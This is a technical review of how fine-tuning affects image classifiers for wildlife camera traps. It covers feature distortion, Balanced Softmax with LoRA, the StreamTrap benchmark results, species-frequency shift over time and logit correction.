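Holding the class vectors fixed raises accuracy on the absent classes. On Office-Home, Tu and colleagues got 43.4% this way instead of 22.4%. But in the nearest-class-mean test of Mai and colleagues, fixing the class vectors lowered the score for absent classes from 73.7% to 69.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 75.8%. They suspect that the training loss pushes down the absent logits in either case, and that it has to distort the features if it can't change the class vectors. This could matter for image-text models, since their class vectors come from a text encoder and are easy to keep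 fixed.

### Evidence that the features suffer after all

Camera traps are the exception in Mai and colleagues' results. On iWildCam, the nearest-class-mean score for absent species is flat, and accuracy within the absent group falls from 33.9% to 27.3%. Most of the damage still comes from choosing the wrong group, because the model gets only 0.6% but would get 27.3% if it always chose the right one. Even that would be below the original model's 33.9%.

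Together, the two scores suggest that the features still hold the information about the absent species but no longer line up with the class vectors used to identify those species. Adding the same constant to the whole group cannot fix this. Mai and colleagues attribute the exception to time, since iWildCam trains on earlier pictures and tests on later ones, and they show for four locations that pictures of the same species have different features in the two periods. This is plausible, but they did not rerun iWildCam with training and test pictures from the same period. Real camera data are also far more lopsided than random halves of a benchmark, and that difference could produce the same result.

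Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, describe a mechanism for this kind of mismatch. They compare full fine-tuning with linear probing, which leaves the encoder alone and trains only the last layer (the class vectors, in the terms used here). A toy example with made-up numbers shows the idea:

- The correct output for an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The pre-trained encoder computes $x_1 + x_2$, which is ideal, and the last layer multiplies the result by a number $v$ that starts at 1. In all the training examples, $x_2$ happens to be zero.
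- Linear probing changes $v$ to 2, and the model is then right everywhere.
- Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and the encoder's weight on $x_1$ at the same time. Both rise to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, because their product has to be 2. The weight on $x_2$ stays at 1, since no training example says anything about it. The model now computes $2x_1 + 1.41x_2$, which fits every training example and is wrong as soon as $x_2$ matters.

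The encoder has changed for inputs like the training data but not for others, and the last layer has adjusted to those changes. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion and prove that it occurs in two-layer linear networks even with infinitely small training steps. Across ten image benchmarks, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on test images like the training data, compared with 83% for linear probing. On images of a different kind, full fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%.

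This contradicts Mai and colleagues less than it seems to, because the two studies test different things. Kumar and colleagues compare how two ways of training perform when the pictures change, whereas Mai and colleagues compare how a model performs on missing classes before and after training. Kumar and colleagues also find that the distortion is worst when the last layer starts out random and has to change a lot. A zero-shot classifier starts with class vectors that already work, so the distortion should be smaller.

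Their remedy is to run linear probing first and full fine-tuning afterwards, so that the last layer is already good when the encoder's weights start to change. Tu and colleagues tried this on Office-Home, and accuracy on the absent classes was 15.6%, compared with 22.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Linear probing on the trained classes also lowers the logits of the absent classes, so the model is probably already biased against them when full fine-tuning begins. Feature distortion is therefore not the main reason why absent classes disappear, though it may well hurt a model when the scene changes, such as when grass grows.

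Rare classes with a few training images raise another concern, which can't be tested with random halves of a benchmark. In *Identifying and Compensating for Feature Deviation in Imbalanced Deep Learning*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that when a network is trained on imbalanced data, the features of a small class's test images differ from those of its training images, and the gap grows as the class gets smaller. A network trained on a few leopard images fits those images but misplaces the features of new ones. The Bayes derivation assumes that $P(x \mid c)$ is the same in training and in use, which no longer holds for the features.

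*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (Shi et al., 2024) similarly finds that heavy fine-tuning, which changes a large share of the parameters, lowers a large pre-trained model's accuracy on the rare classes, and that light fine-tuning works better. It, too, attributes this to features that differ between the training and test images of a class.

The StreamTrap results of 2026 are also hard to reconcile with the idea that full fine-tuning leaves BioCLIP 2's features intact and only biases the logits toward common classes. Jeon and colleagues retrained the naive oracle model at 20 cameras with Balanced Softmax, a loss that uses the class counts during training to cancel this bias. If the bias were the whole problem, accuracy should have risen, but it was 85.1%, compared with 85.9% for plain cross-entropy. Balanced Softmax brought a clear gain only when combined with LoRA, which trains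 far fewer parameters. These results are averages with no margin of error, and a loss that removes the bias in theory may not do so fully in practice.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

Adding the same constant to the logits of all the absent classes can distinguish between these explanations. Some constant will restore accuracy on those classes if the damage is a uniform bias, but none will if the features are damaged or no longer match the class vectors.

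Mai and colleagues measure this with a single number. They add a constant to the logits of all absent classes, vary it from very low to very high, and plot accuracy on the trained classes against accuracy on the absent ones. The area under this curve doesn't depend on how biased the model was to begin with. Fine-tuning raises the area from 0.08 to 0.44 on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, from 0.44 to 0.59 on VTAB, and from 0.50 to 0.63 on Office-Home, but lowers it from 0.156 to 0.130 on iWildCam.

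To adapt the test to classes that are rare rather than absent, one would compute the class averages twice, once from the training images and once from held-out images, and compare the accuracies. If only the held-out averages work well, the features of new images still separate the classes but have moved away from those of the training images, which is the deviation that Ye and colleagues describe. If both work well and the classifier still fails, the problem is in the logits.

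Running these checks on the naive StreamTrap models would resolve much of the uncertainty, because the result could depend on the training settings. Mai and colleagues tested six optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes) on Office-Home, each with four learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which they used in their main experiments, improved the area under the curve at almost every setting. Adam and other adaptive optimisers matched it at small learning rates but did noticeably worse when the settings were badly chosen.

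Adaptive optimisers divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a parameter with a tiny gradient can still take a full-sized step. This may partly explain the difference between adaptive optimisers and plain gradient descent. When a class is absent from the training data, the gradient that lowers its predicted probability shrinks as that probability approaches zero. An adaptive optimiser could keep lowering it long after plain gradient descent had almost stopped.

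Jeon and colleagues use AdamW, a variant of Adam. Results on Office-Home can't establish whether their learning rate is small for BioCLIP 2 and a thousand pictures from one camera. A smaller rate isn't guaranteed to be enough either, because the distortion in Kumar and colleagues' proof occurs at any rate if training runs to the end.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the type of network and the choice of classes. On ImageNet-S, Mai and colleagues saw accuracy on absent classes fall from 23.4% to 5.3% with a ResNet-50, but only from 21.9% to 19.3% with a vision transformer. This is encouraging for cameras because BioCLIP 2 also uses a vision transformer. However, the features of absent classes improved less when fine-tuning included only a few classes, or only classes of one kind, such as dogs. A camera with eight species, two of which supply most of the pictures, is close to these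 less favourable conditions.

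## Which changes to training make an update help?

Jeon and colleagues replaced the naive update's cross-entropy loss with Balanced Softmax, a loss that includes the class counts, and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the pre-trained parameters fixed and trains a small number of new ones. On the 20 cameras where naive updating lowered average accuracy over time from 75.8% to 53.2%, updating with both changes raised it to 82.2%. In the one experiment that separates the two changes, neither has much effect by itself, and nobody has yet shown why.

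### Balanced Softmax

Balanced Softmax, which dates from 2020, multiplies the exponential of each logit by $n_c$, the number of training images of that class:

$$L(x, y) = -\log \frac{n_y \exp(\eta_y(x))}{\sum_c n_c \exp(\eta_c(x))}$$

Multiplying by $n_c$ has the same effect as adding $\log n_c$ to the logit, so the loss is ordinary cross-entropy on shifted logits. The shift applies only during training. To classify a new picture, the program picks the class with the largest $\eta_c(x)$.

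A model that fits its training data still has to reproduce the class frequencies in those data. With ordinary cross-entropy, the logits must therefore include the term $\log \pi_c$, as the derivation from Bayes' rule showed. Balanced Softmax adds that term to the logits when computing the training loss, so the model only has to learn logits equal to $\log P(x \mid c)$ plus a constant shared by all classes.

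The earlier picture fits a leopard four times as well as an impala. If the training set has 900 impala and 100 leopards, a perfect fit under either loss gives leopard a training probability of 4/13, or about 31%. With cross-entropy, the leopard logit ends up 0.8 below the impala logit. With Balanced Softmax, the counts already put leopard 2.2 behind, so its logit has to end up 1.4 above impala's to reach the same 31%. Predicting without the counts then gives leopard 80%, which is the right answer if both animals are equally common.

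If the mix stays at nine to one, however, nine out of 13 such pictures show an impala, so the model gets most of them wrong. It finds more leopards but also reports more false ones, which on balance improves balanced accuracy. An operator who expects the old mix to continue and cares about ordinary accuracy could add the log counts back before classifying.

The loss protects rare classes by changing the gradient, which has the same form as before except that the count-weighted probability replaces $p_c(x)$. For the picture with logits of 6 for impala, 5 for zebra and 4 for leopard, the ordinary softmax gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. With 900, 90 and 10 training images, the weighted probabilities are 96.3%, 3.5% and 0.14%. If the picture shows an impala, the downward push on the leopard logit shrinks from 0.09 to about 0.0014. If it shows a leopard, the upward push on that logit grows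 from 0.91 to nearly 1.

An absent class has $n_c = 0$, so it drops out of the formula and its logit gets no direct push in either direction. In effect, training removes the species from the list of possible answers, and the operator puts it back afterwards. The GitHub user e96031413 (2021) posted a copy of the code for this loss that behaves in the same way. It adds the logarithm of each count to the logits without treating zeros specially. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, whose exponential is zero, so the class disappears from the sum. (A single image with that label would make the loss infinite. A programmer who avoids this by replacing zero with one would bring a small downward push back.)

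This doesn't fully protect an absent class. The loss stays the same if the logits of all the trained classes rise by the same amount, so it doesn't determine how those classes compare with the absent ones. The update also changes the encoder's output for every picture, so a leopard photographed next month may get a higher impala logit than before. The operator may therefore still need to correct the logits after training.

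### Low-rank adaptation

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes information between the patches in its attention layers. These layers multiply the vectors by large matrices, which is where Jeon and colleagues apply LoRA. It keeps each weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$, where $r$ is the rank, 8 in these experiments. For $d = 1{,}024$, a common width in large vision transformers, $W$ contains 1,048,576 numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together contain 16,384, or 1.6% as many. In an encoder of roughly 300 million numbers, with 24 layers and four matrices like $W$ in each, training would adjust about 1.6 million. Programs usually set $B$ to zero at the start, so the model is identical to the zero-shot classifier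 before the first training step.

The thin matrices limit what training can change. $A$ reduces a vector of 1,024 numbers to eight, and $B$ builds the whole correction from those eight. Any part of the input that $A$ maps to zero goes through the layer as before. The layer can learn a few new responses, perhaps to infrared light, but keeps most of its existing behaviour. Having fewer parameters to adjust should also make the model less likely to memorise ten leopard pictures.

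The argument is plausible but not conclusive. The rank limits the number of directions in which a layer can change its output, but not the size of the change. Small changes in 24 successive layers can also add up.

### The two changes alone and together

Jeon and colleagues compared eight combinations of loss and training method at 20 cameras in the oracle setting. They chose cameras that span the range of gaps between the naive oracle model and the zero-shot classifier, so this set differs from the 20 cameras in the test over time.

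| Loss | What training changes | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | All parameters | 85.9 |
| Balanced Softmax | All parameters | 85.1 |
| Class-balanced focal loss | All parameters | 83.2 |
| Class-dependent temperatures | All parameters | 83.2 |
| Cross-entropy | LoRA | 86.0 |
| Cross-entropy | Adapters | 85.3 |
| Cross-entropy | Prompt tuning | 76.6 |
| Balanced Softmax | LoRA | 90.3 |

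According to the paper's main text, each change alone improves the model by less than one point, but by the paper's own figures, Balanced Softmax alone makes it 0.8 points worse and LoRA alone makes it 0.1 points better. If these effects added up, the two together would give about 85.2%, but the actual result is five points higher.

One explanation is that the naive model has two faults, memorisation and a bias towards common classes, and either is enough to spoil a prediction. When training can change every parameter, the network may memorise its few leopard images. If it separates those images from the impala by 20 in the logits, the 2.2 difference that Balanced Softmax makes has little effect, and new leopard images still get features unlike the memorised ones. LoRA limits memorisation, but training with cross-entropy still lowers the scores of rare classes relative to common ones. Correcting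 both faults therefore requires LoRA and Balanced Softmax together.

The class vectors could also play a part. Jeon and colleagues write that the light methods update only newly introduced parameters. If this is literally true, the class vectors stay fixed in the LoRA runs. Training with cross-entropy can then bias predictions towards impala only by moving the features of many pictures towards the impala vector, the kind of distortion Mai and colleagues suspected when they fixed the class vectors. Balanced Softmax removes the pressure to move the features this way.

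Neither account fully explains why the two changes together gain 4.4 points over the naive model when each alone does almost nothing. That would require nearly all the avoidable errors to involve both faults at once. Running the nearest-class-mean test on all four models could help check this, because it would show whether LoRA preserves the features better.

The stopping rule may also distort the comparison. For the oracle models, Jeon and colleagues decide when to stop training by testing the model on two images per class, drawn at random from the training set, or 16 images at a camera with eight species. If some come from the same burst as images the model trains on, the model can get them right by memorising, and training will go on for too long. This would probably hurt full fine-tuning more than LoRA. Differences of less than a point also mean little without margins of error.

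The gain can't come only from training few parameters, because the other methods that do so perform worse than LoRA. Adapters are small modules, placed after the main parts of every layer, that reduce each vector to eight numbers and then expand it again. Prompt tuning adds ten trainable vectors to the patches in every layer. In a network of the size above, it trains about a sixth as many parameters as LoRA, yet its accuracy is nine points below that of full fine-tuning.

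Prompt tuning may have learned too little. The paper lists one maximum learning rate, $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, and newly added parameters often need larger steps than pre-trained ones. The table therefore compares the methods at one setting, which may not be the best for each. The comparison is still useful to an operator who has no time to tune settings.

### Other losses and resampling

Class-balanced focal loss gives more weight to images of rare classes and less to images that the model already gets right. With the setting used in these experiments, the class-balancing part gives an image from a class of ten images about 60 times the weight of one from a class of 900. Ye and colleagues' method, class-dependent temperatures, divides each logit during training by a number that is larger for rarer classes. With ten leopard images and 900 impala images, it divides the leopard logit by about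 3.9 in these experiments, so the model has to learn a larger leopard logit to get the same training probability.

Jeon and colleagues prefer Balanced Softmax partly because, unlike both alternatives, it has no settings to tune. That is a good practical reason, but the accuracy figures are weaker support. They tested the alternatives only with full fine-tuning, where Balanced Softmax also lowered accuracy. Either alternative might do as well as Balanced Softmax when combined with LoRA.

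An operator could also change the data by oversampling, which shows the model the rare images more often, or undersampling, which leaves out some of the common ones. If each leopard picture appears nine times as often, a nine-to-one training set becomes balanced, and a perfect fit gives the same logits as Balanced Softmax. But repeating ten leopard pictures 90 times each adds no new leopards and makes it easier for the model to memorise those pictures. Undersampling 900 impala and 90 zebra pictures to match ten leopard pictures leaves only 30 pictures in total.

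Neither kind of resampling helps an absent class, since it has no images to repeat. With cross-entropy, every image in the resampled set still lowers the absent class's logit. Giving rare images extra weight has the same limitation, whereas Balanced Softmax removes the absent class from the loss. The StreamTrap comparison doesn't include resampling, so its effect at these cameras is unknown.

Research on long-tail learning, where training sets have a few common classes and many rare ones, gives some independent support for light fine-tuning. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, report that their light method beats earlier approaches with less training time and fewer trained parameters. Shi, Wei and Li (2025) extend the method in *LIFT+* and again find that changing a large share of the parameters harms performance on the rare classes.

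This seems to conflict with the StreamTrap table, where LoRA with cross-entropy is no better than full fine-tuning. The results would be consistent if the long-tail comparisons already used a loss that corrects for class counts, because light training has a clear advantage at the cameras once Balanced Softmax is used. The data may also explain the difference, since a camera with eight species and thousands of near-identical frames is an unusual long-tail problem. The comparison by Jeon and colleagues seems to be the only one of its kind for 2026.

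### Results across all 546 cameras

Jeon and colleagues then trained oracle models with the improved recipe, Balanced Softmax plus LoRA, at every camera in the benchmark. The oracle model beat the zero-shot classifier at 474 cameras (87%), up from 332 (61%) with naive training. Because these are oracle models, the counts show how well the recipe handles imbalance but don't predict how often a real update will help.

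At the other 72 cameras, the zero-shot classifier is still at least as good as the updated one, though the gap is at most five points at 48 of them. With small test sets, some of these results could be luck, and so could some of the narrow wins among the 474.

Jeon and colleagues count 22 cameras with larger gaps, which leaves two of the 72 unaccounted for. At 16 of the 22, the gap is between five and ten points, which they attribute to poor images. By design, the benchmark includes pictures in which blur, bad exposure or sensor noise makes the animal hard to see. They suggest that such pictures mislead a model that trains on them, while the zero-shot classifier never learns from them. They support this explanation with example pictures but didn't test it directly by retraining the models without the bad images.

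The last six cameras, which lose more than ten points, are the ones with the apparent day-night mismatch between training and test pictures. The mismatch comes partly from how the benchmark divides its data.

### Results over time

The most important test for an operator uses only past labels. The table shows how the improved recipe performed at the same ten cameras as the earlier table of naive updates.

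| Camera | Zero-shot (%) | After updating with the improved recipe (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot APNR, South Africa (K082) | 97.7 | 98.7 | +1.0 |
| Serengeti, Tanzania (G13) | 86.1 | 79.4 | −6.7 |
| New Zealand (PS1_CAM7709) | 84.3 | 79.2 | −5.1 |
| Enonkishu, Kenya (C02) | 81.2 | 88.3 | +7.1 |
| Serengeti, Tanzania (M13) | 77.1 | 78.7 | +1.6 |
| Orinoquía, Colombia (N04) | 73.8 | 70.1 | −3.7 |
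| Kgalagadi, southern Africa (KHOLA08) | 67.1 | 86.9 | +19.8 |
| New Zealand (EFH_HCAMH03) | 66.0 | 76.6 | +10.6 |
| Camdeboo, South Africa (B04) | 62.2 | 88.9 | +26.7 |
| New Zealand (EFD_DCAMB02) | 55.8 | 82.6 | +26.8 |
| Average of all 20 | 75.8 | 82.2 | +6.4 |

The recipe beats naive updating at all 20 cameras, by 29 points on average, compared with a gain of 4.4 points in the oracle setting. The two results come from different cameras, but early training sets are also smaller when the model is updated over time, and more likely to lack a species altogether, which is where Balanced Softmax should help most. Nobody has tested the two changes separately over time, so how much each contributes to the 29 points is unknown.

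The recipe's results are less impressive when compared with the zero-shot classifier. In Jeon and colleagues' table, the recipe scores 1.0 to 6.7 points lower than the zero-shot classifier at five of the 20 cameras, although they write that it consistently outperforms it. Almost all of the average gain comes from cameras where the zero-shot classifier was weak. The ten cameras with the lowest zero-shot accuracy gain 12.6 points on average, compared with 0.1 for the ten with the highest. A camera where the zero-shot classifier already scores 97.7% has little room to improve, but that doesn't explain why accuracy falls at one where it scores 86.1%.

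Two of the five exceptions, the New Zealand camera PS1_CAM7709 and the Colombian one, have only six intervals each. Each camera's average therefore comes from five tests, and in the first test the model had trained on a single interval. Short records may be part of the problem, but two cameras are too few to establish this.

The recipe can also do worse than the naive update. At the Serengeti camera L04, the recipe recovers most of the steep loss from naive updating and reaches 79.1%. But at another Serengeti camera, B04, where naive updating had helped, the recipe reaches 82.1%, below the zero-shot classifier's 85.7%.

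The recipe loses at five of these 20 cameras, but it may fall short at a higher rate across the whole benchmark. The oracle model trained with the recipe beats the zero-shot classifier at all 20, so none of the 72 difficult cameras is among them.

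## What does change over time add to the problem?

On the same 20 cameras, an oracle model trained with the improved recipe averages 90.4%, while the accumulated model averages 82.2%. Jeon and colleagues attribute this gap of about eight points mainly to changes from one interval to the next. They may be right, but the two models also differ in other ways, and a change in species frequencies affects the score less directly than one might expect.

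### What changes in front of a fixed camera

Vegetation grows and dies back with the seasons, weather and light vary from day to day, and animals migrate. The camera can also move. *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models in IoT-Enabled Camera Traps for Efficient Adaptation* (Rastikerdar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows two Serengeti cameras whose backgrounds change with the seasons and a third whose position shifted.

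They divided each camera's pictures into three equal periods. They trained a small classifier on pictures from 154 other locations plus the first fifth of the first period, then tested it on the rest of the first period and on the last period. Between the two tests, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 52.1% and from 87.9% to 63.8% at the two cameras where the seasons changed the scene, and from 67.9% to 59.2% at the one that had moved. Three cameras are too few to rank the causes. The figures also appear to be ordinary accuracies, so a change in the mix of species could explain part of the drop.

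Rastikerdar and colleagues built WildFiT, a system that lets a camera retrain its own classifier in the field. It relies on their observation that backgrounds change more often than the animals' appearance, as when the grass behind a zebra changes between March and August. WildFiT therefore stores cut-out animals from older labelled pictures and pastes them onto recent pictures of the empty scene. This gives it training pictures with the current background before any animal has appeared in front of it.

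The table shows WildFiT's average accuracy in percent on three collections, as its responses to change are added one at a time.

| Training | Serengeti S1 | Serengeti S4 | Enonkishu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on 80 early backgrounds | 79.8 | 74.7 | 66.0 |
| Again when backgrounds change | 91.1 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Again when backgrounds or species frequencies change | 91.6 | 88.9 | 76.2 |

Responding to new backgrounds adds 10 to 12 points, and responding to new species frequencies adds less than two more. The comparison favours backgrounds in several ways, so it doesn't establish that they cause most of the harm. The response to frequencies was added second, when the earlier updates may already have fixed some of the same errors. The step from the first row to the second also adds more rounds of training and a larger pool of backgrounds (up to 400 in one collection), so some of the gain may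 come from variety. And WildFiT's classifier has to recognise scenes without animals, because "empty" is one of its classes, whereas StreamTrap leaves out empty pictures and crops the rest around the animal.

Conditions can also change within one of StreamTrap's intervals. At one Serengeti camera, WildFiT retrained seven times in 37 days, although it was set to retrain at any predicted loss of accuracy, however small.

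### A measure of changing species frequencies

Jeon and colleagues measure changes in the mix of species with a quantity they call temporal class distribution shift, or TCDS. Let $s_{c,j}$ be the share of images in interval $j$ that show species $c$. For each pair of neighbouring intervals, one adds up the absolute changes in the shares:

$$d_j = \sum_c \left|s_{c,j+1} - s_{c,j}\right|$$

TCDS is the average of these sums over all the pairs. For a camera with $n$ intervals,

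$$\text{TCDS} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

Suppose impala, zebra and wildebeest have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first interval, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 in the second, and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 again in the third. Between the first two intervals, the impala share changes by 0.4, the zebra share by 0 and the wildebeest share by 0.4, for a total of 0.8. The total change between the second and third intervals is also 0.8, so the TCDS is 0.8. The TCDS can range from 0, when the mix never changes, to 2, when neighbouring intervals have no species in common.

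Half the TCDS is easier to interpret, because it is the share of pictures that would have to show a different species for the two mixes to match. In the example, this is 40%. Jeon and colleagues give two real cameras as illustrations, with TCDS values of 0.7712 and 0.1166, or about 39% and 6% of pictures. On their project page, they describe high values as the norm in the benchmark but don't say what counts as high.

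TCDS does not measure changes in the background. If the grass grows from ankle height up to the lens while the same species walk past in the same proportions, TCDS is zero.

Chance variation also raises TCDS. Suppose the true class shares stay at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and each interval has 200 independent pictures. Chance alone then produces a TCDS of about 0.09. If the 200 pictures are instead 20 bursts of ten, chance produces about 0.3. The class mix at the camera with a TCDS of 0.1166 may therefore hardly change, depending on how many pictures the camera takes. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the TCDS of 0.7712.

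A third weakness is that TCDS can't distinguish a returning season from a lasting change. If the third interval in the example instead had shares of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, TCDS would still be 0.8, but the camera would have a mix it has never had before. The difference matters for an accumulated model, which trains on all earlier intervals together. If the first two intervals are equally large, their combined shares are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The summed difference from the third interval is 0.4 if the old mix returns and 0.8 if the new one appears. Comparing each interval with all earlier intervals would therefore describe the operator's situation better than comparing it with only the previous one. If a season returns, the operator could also consider reusing an earlier model.

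Jeon and colleagues don't report how TCDS relates to the accuracy lost at each camera, so we don't know whether updating goes worst at the cameras with the most variable mix.

### What a balanced test does to a change in frequencies

A large change in species frequencies doesn't directly lower the score, because StreamTrap's test parts are class-balanced and balanced accuracy gives every species the same weight anyway. For example, suppose a model gets 95% of impala and 60% of leopards right. If the mix goes from nine impala per leopard to equal numbers, its ordinary accuracy falls from 91.5% to 77.5%, but its balanced accuracy stays at 77.5%.

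Pure label shift does not change the expected balanced accuracy of a fixed model, as long as the test covers the same species. The accuracy for one class estimates the probability that the model correctly labels a picture of that class. That probability depends on the model and on what pictures of the class look like, $P(x \mid y)$, and label shift by definition changes neither.

Frequencies can still matter, because they determine which species are in the test. Suppose a camera photographs only impala and zebra in March, and wildebeest arrive in April. April's test then has three species, each worth a third of the score. A model trained on March's pictures loses 33 points if it gets every wildebeest wrong, whether wildebeest make up 5% of April's pictures or 60%. This assumes April has at least ten wildebeest pictures, the minimum for the main evaluation.

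How often each species appears also determines how many training images it has by the time of the test. Balanced Softmax corrects the bias that unequal counts cause, but it can't teach the model anything about a species with no images, or much about one with twelve. Once migrating wildebeest have been photographed and labelled, their images stay in the accumulated model's training data, so a migration should lower accuracy mainly the first time it happens.

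Much of the problem of changing frequencies is therefore class imbalance, with counts that vary by month. A change in appearance is a separate problem because it affects accuracy directly. If leopards become harder to see in tall grass, accuracy for leopards falls regardless of how many there are.

### Is time responsible for the remaining gap?

The gap between the accumulated and oracle models varies a lot between the 20 cameras. It is zero at the South African camera K082, where both score 98.7%, and 18.4 points at the Colombian camera N04. The gap averages about 6.5 points over all 116 cameras with complete results, compared with 8.2 points over the original 20.

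Change over time is one possible cause of the gap between the accumulated model and the oracle, but the oracle also trains on more data. If all intervals are the same size, the accumulated model trains on half as many images as the oracle, averaged over its rounds. In the first round at a camera with 20 intervals, it trains on a twentieth as many. The two cameras with only six intervals have gaps of 18.4 and 12.3 points, both above average. This would be expected if small training sets caused much of the gap, but two cameras are weak evidence.

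The oracle has also trained on more species. It should have seen at least some pictures of every species in the main test, while the accumulated model may have seen none of a species that arrived late. Pictures of that species from anywhere, perhaps from a neighbouring camera, would help without the operator having to predict future conditions, so this could be called an effect of time only in the sense that the species arrived late.

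The oracle also trains on pictures from the same interval it is tested on. These have the same grass height, the same light and quite possibly the same herd. Keeping each burst together prevents frames taken seconds apart from being divided between the training and test sets, but two bursts taken ten minutes apart can still end up in different sets. Some of the oracle's advantage may therefore come from being tested on near-repeats of scenes it has trained on. An operator could never have had this advantage, even at a site where nothing changes from month to month.

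The averages don't cover quite the same tests, either. The oracle's average includes the first interval, which no accumulated model is tested on because there is no earlier interval to train on. The pictures used to decide when to stop training also differ between the two models.

Changes in appearance probably explain some of the gap, given how much accuracy fell at the cameras that Rastikerdar and colleagues tested. But the comparison doesn't support the claim that these changes are the main cause.

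### How to separate the causes

An experiment with matched training sets would help isolate the effect of change over time. For each tested interval, researchers would take the species that have training pictures both from that interval and from before it. They would train one model on the earlier pictures and another on pictures from the interval, with the same number per species. If there are 40 earlier pictures of zebra and 25 from the interval, each model gets 25. Both models would use the same recipe and stopping rule and label the same held-out pictures. Any consistent difference between them would then come from when the training pictures were taken.

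Next, adding pictures of the missing species would show how much class coverage matters, and then adding all the remaining pictures would show the effect of quantity. Researchers should repeat the additions in a different order, because the measured effect of each one can depend on what was added before it, as with WildFiT. They should also leave out training pictures taken within an hour or so of a test picture, so that near-duplicates don't inflate the test score.

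Another check needs no new training if the models have been saved. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) train a model on all data up to a given period and test it on every period, earlier and later. They put the scores in a table with one row per model. Every score in a row comes from the same model, so differences in the amount of training data can't explain a fall in accuracy along the row.

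One of their datasets also nearly rules out class frequencies as the cause of lost accuracy. It has 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, to be classified as male or female. The two classes stay roughly equal in number throughout, while hairstyles and clothes change. Accuracy still falls as the time between training and testing grows, which shows that changes in appearance can reduce accuracy even when class frequencies barely change. Across this dataset and two text collections, Holzinger and Colletti find that frozen pre-trained encoders lose accuracy more gradually than the models that do best within their training period. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to wildlife cameras, because a century of changes in fashion is too different from a year of changes in grass.

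Researchers could easily run the same comparison on StreamTrap by testing each accumulated model on held-out pictures from its latest training interval and from the next one, counting only species that appear in both. Label shift alone can't lower balanced accuracy in this comparison, so a consistent fall from the first test to the second would point to changed appearance. But some of the fall could come from held-out pictures that nearly repeat training pictures, which would raise accuracy on the training interval.

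Researchers can also change how often each species appears without altering the pictures. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) does this with iWildCam, first testing on new cameras with their natural differences and then adding an artificial change in the mix of species. The same design could be used for a single camera over time, but the published test compares different cameras. Rastikerdar and colleagues come closer to separating the two kinds of change over time. In one test, backgrounds change while species frequencies stay uniform, and in another, frequencies change while the pool of backgrounds stays fixed. However, those tests compare retraining schedules and don't measure how much each kind of change reduces accuracy. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured this with real labelled pictures from fixed cameras.

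The causes are even harder to tell apart without labels. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a method for identifying whether a change in medical images comes from a change in how common a disease is, a change in the images themselves, or both. According to the paper, the two kinds of change can have similar effects on a model's outputs. The same problem can arise with wildlife cameras, because WildFiT estimates species frequencies from its own predictions. If rain makes its classifier mistake zebra for wildebeest, WildFiT will record an increase in wildebeest that did not happen. An operator can check for this error by labeling even a modest random sample of each month's pictures.

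## How much can post-processing recover?

Post-processing changes a trained model's outputs or parameters without further training. Jeon and colleagues tested three methods on accumulated models trained with the improved recipe. One adds a constant to some of the logits, another moves the parameters part of the way back to BioCLIP 2, and the third replaces the newest model with an older one. At 50 cameras, using whichever method did best at each camera raised average balanced accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%, close to the oracle model's 87.0%. But they chose the settings using labels from the same future pictures they used to score the models, so an operator should expect a smaller gain.

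### Adding a constant to some of the logits

Logit correction adds a constant $\gamma$ to the logits of a chosen set of classes $A$ and leaves the other logits alone:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \left(\eta_c(x) + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[c \in A]\right)$$

Mai and colleagues borrowed the method from research on recognising classes that have no training examples, and put all the absent classes in $A$. Jeon and colleagues also include classes with very few images. Fine-tuning lowers the logits of absent classes, often by similar amounts, and the constant counteracts this bias. The correction can still be useful after training with Balanced Softmax, which leaves the level of those logits undetermined.

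Suppose $A$ contains only leopards and $\gamma$ is 2. A picture of a leopard gets a logit of 2.0 for leopard and 3.5 for impala, so the model misclassifies it as an impala. The correction raises the leopard logit to 4.0, which makes the prediction correct. A picture of an impala gets 2.2 for leopard and 3.8 for impala. The correction raises its leopard logit to 4.2, so the model now misclassifies a picture it had classified correctly.

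With these two species, the correction changes "impala" to "leopard" wherever impala leads by less than 2. The leads in the example are 1.5 and 1.6, so a constant of 1.55 would get both pictures right. Over thousands of pictures, however, the leads on leopard and impala pictures will overlap, so any constant large enough to recover many leopards will also mislabel some impala as leopards.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the measure. Suppose a month has 100 impala pictures and ten leopard pictures, and the correction fixes the labels of four leopards but changes the labels of ten correctly identified impala to "leopard". Accuracy rises by 40 points on leopards and falls by 10 on impala, so balanced accuracy rises by 15 points. But the model now gets six fewer pictures right overall, and ten of its 14 new leopard labels are wrong.

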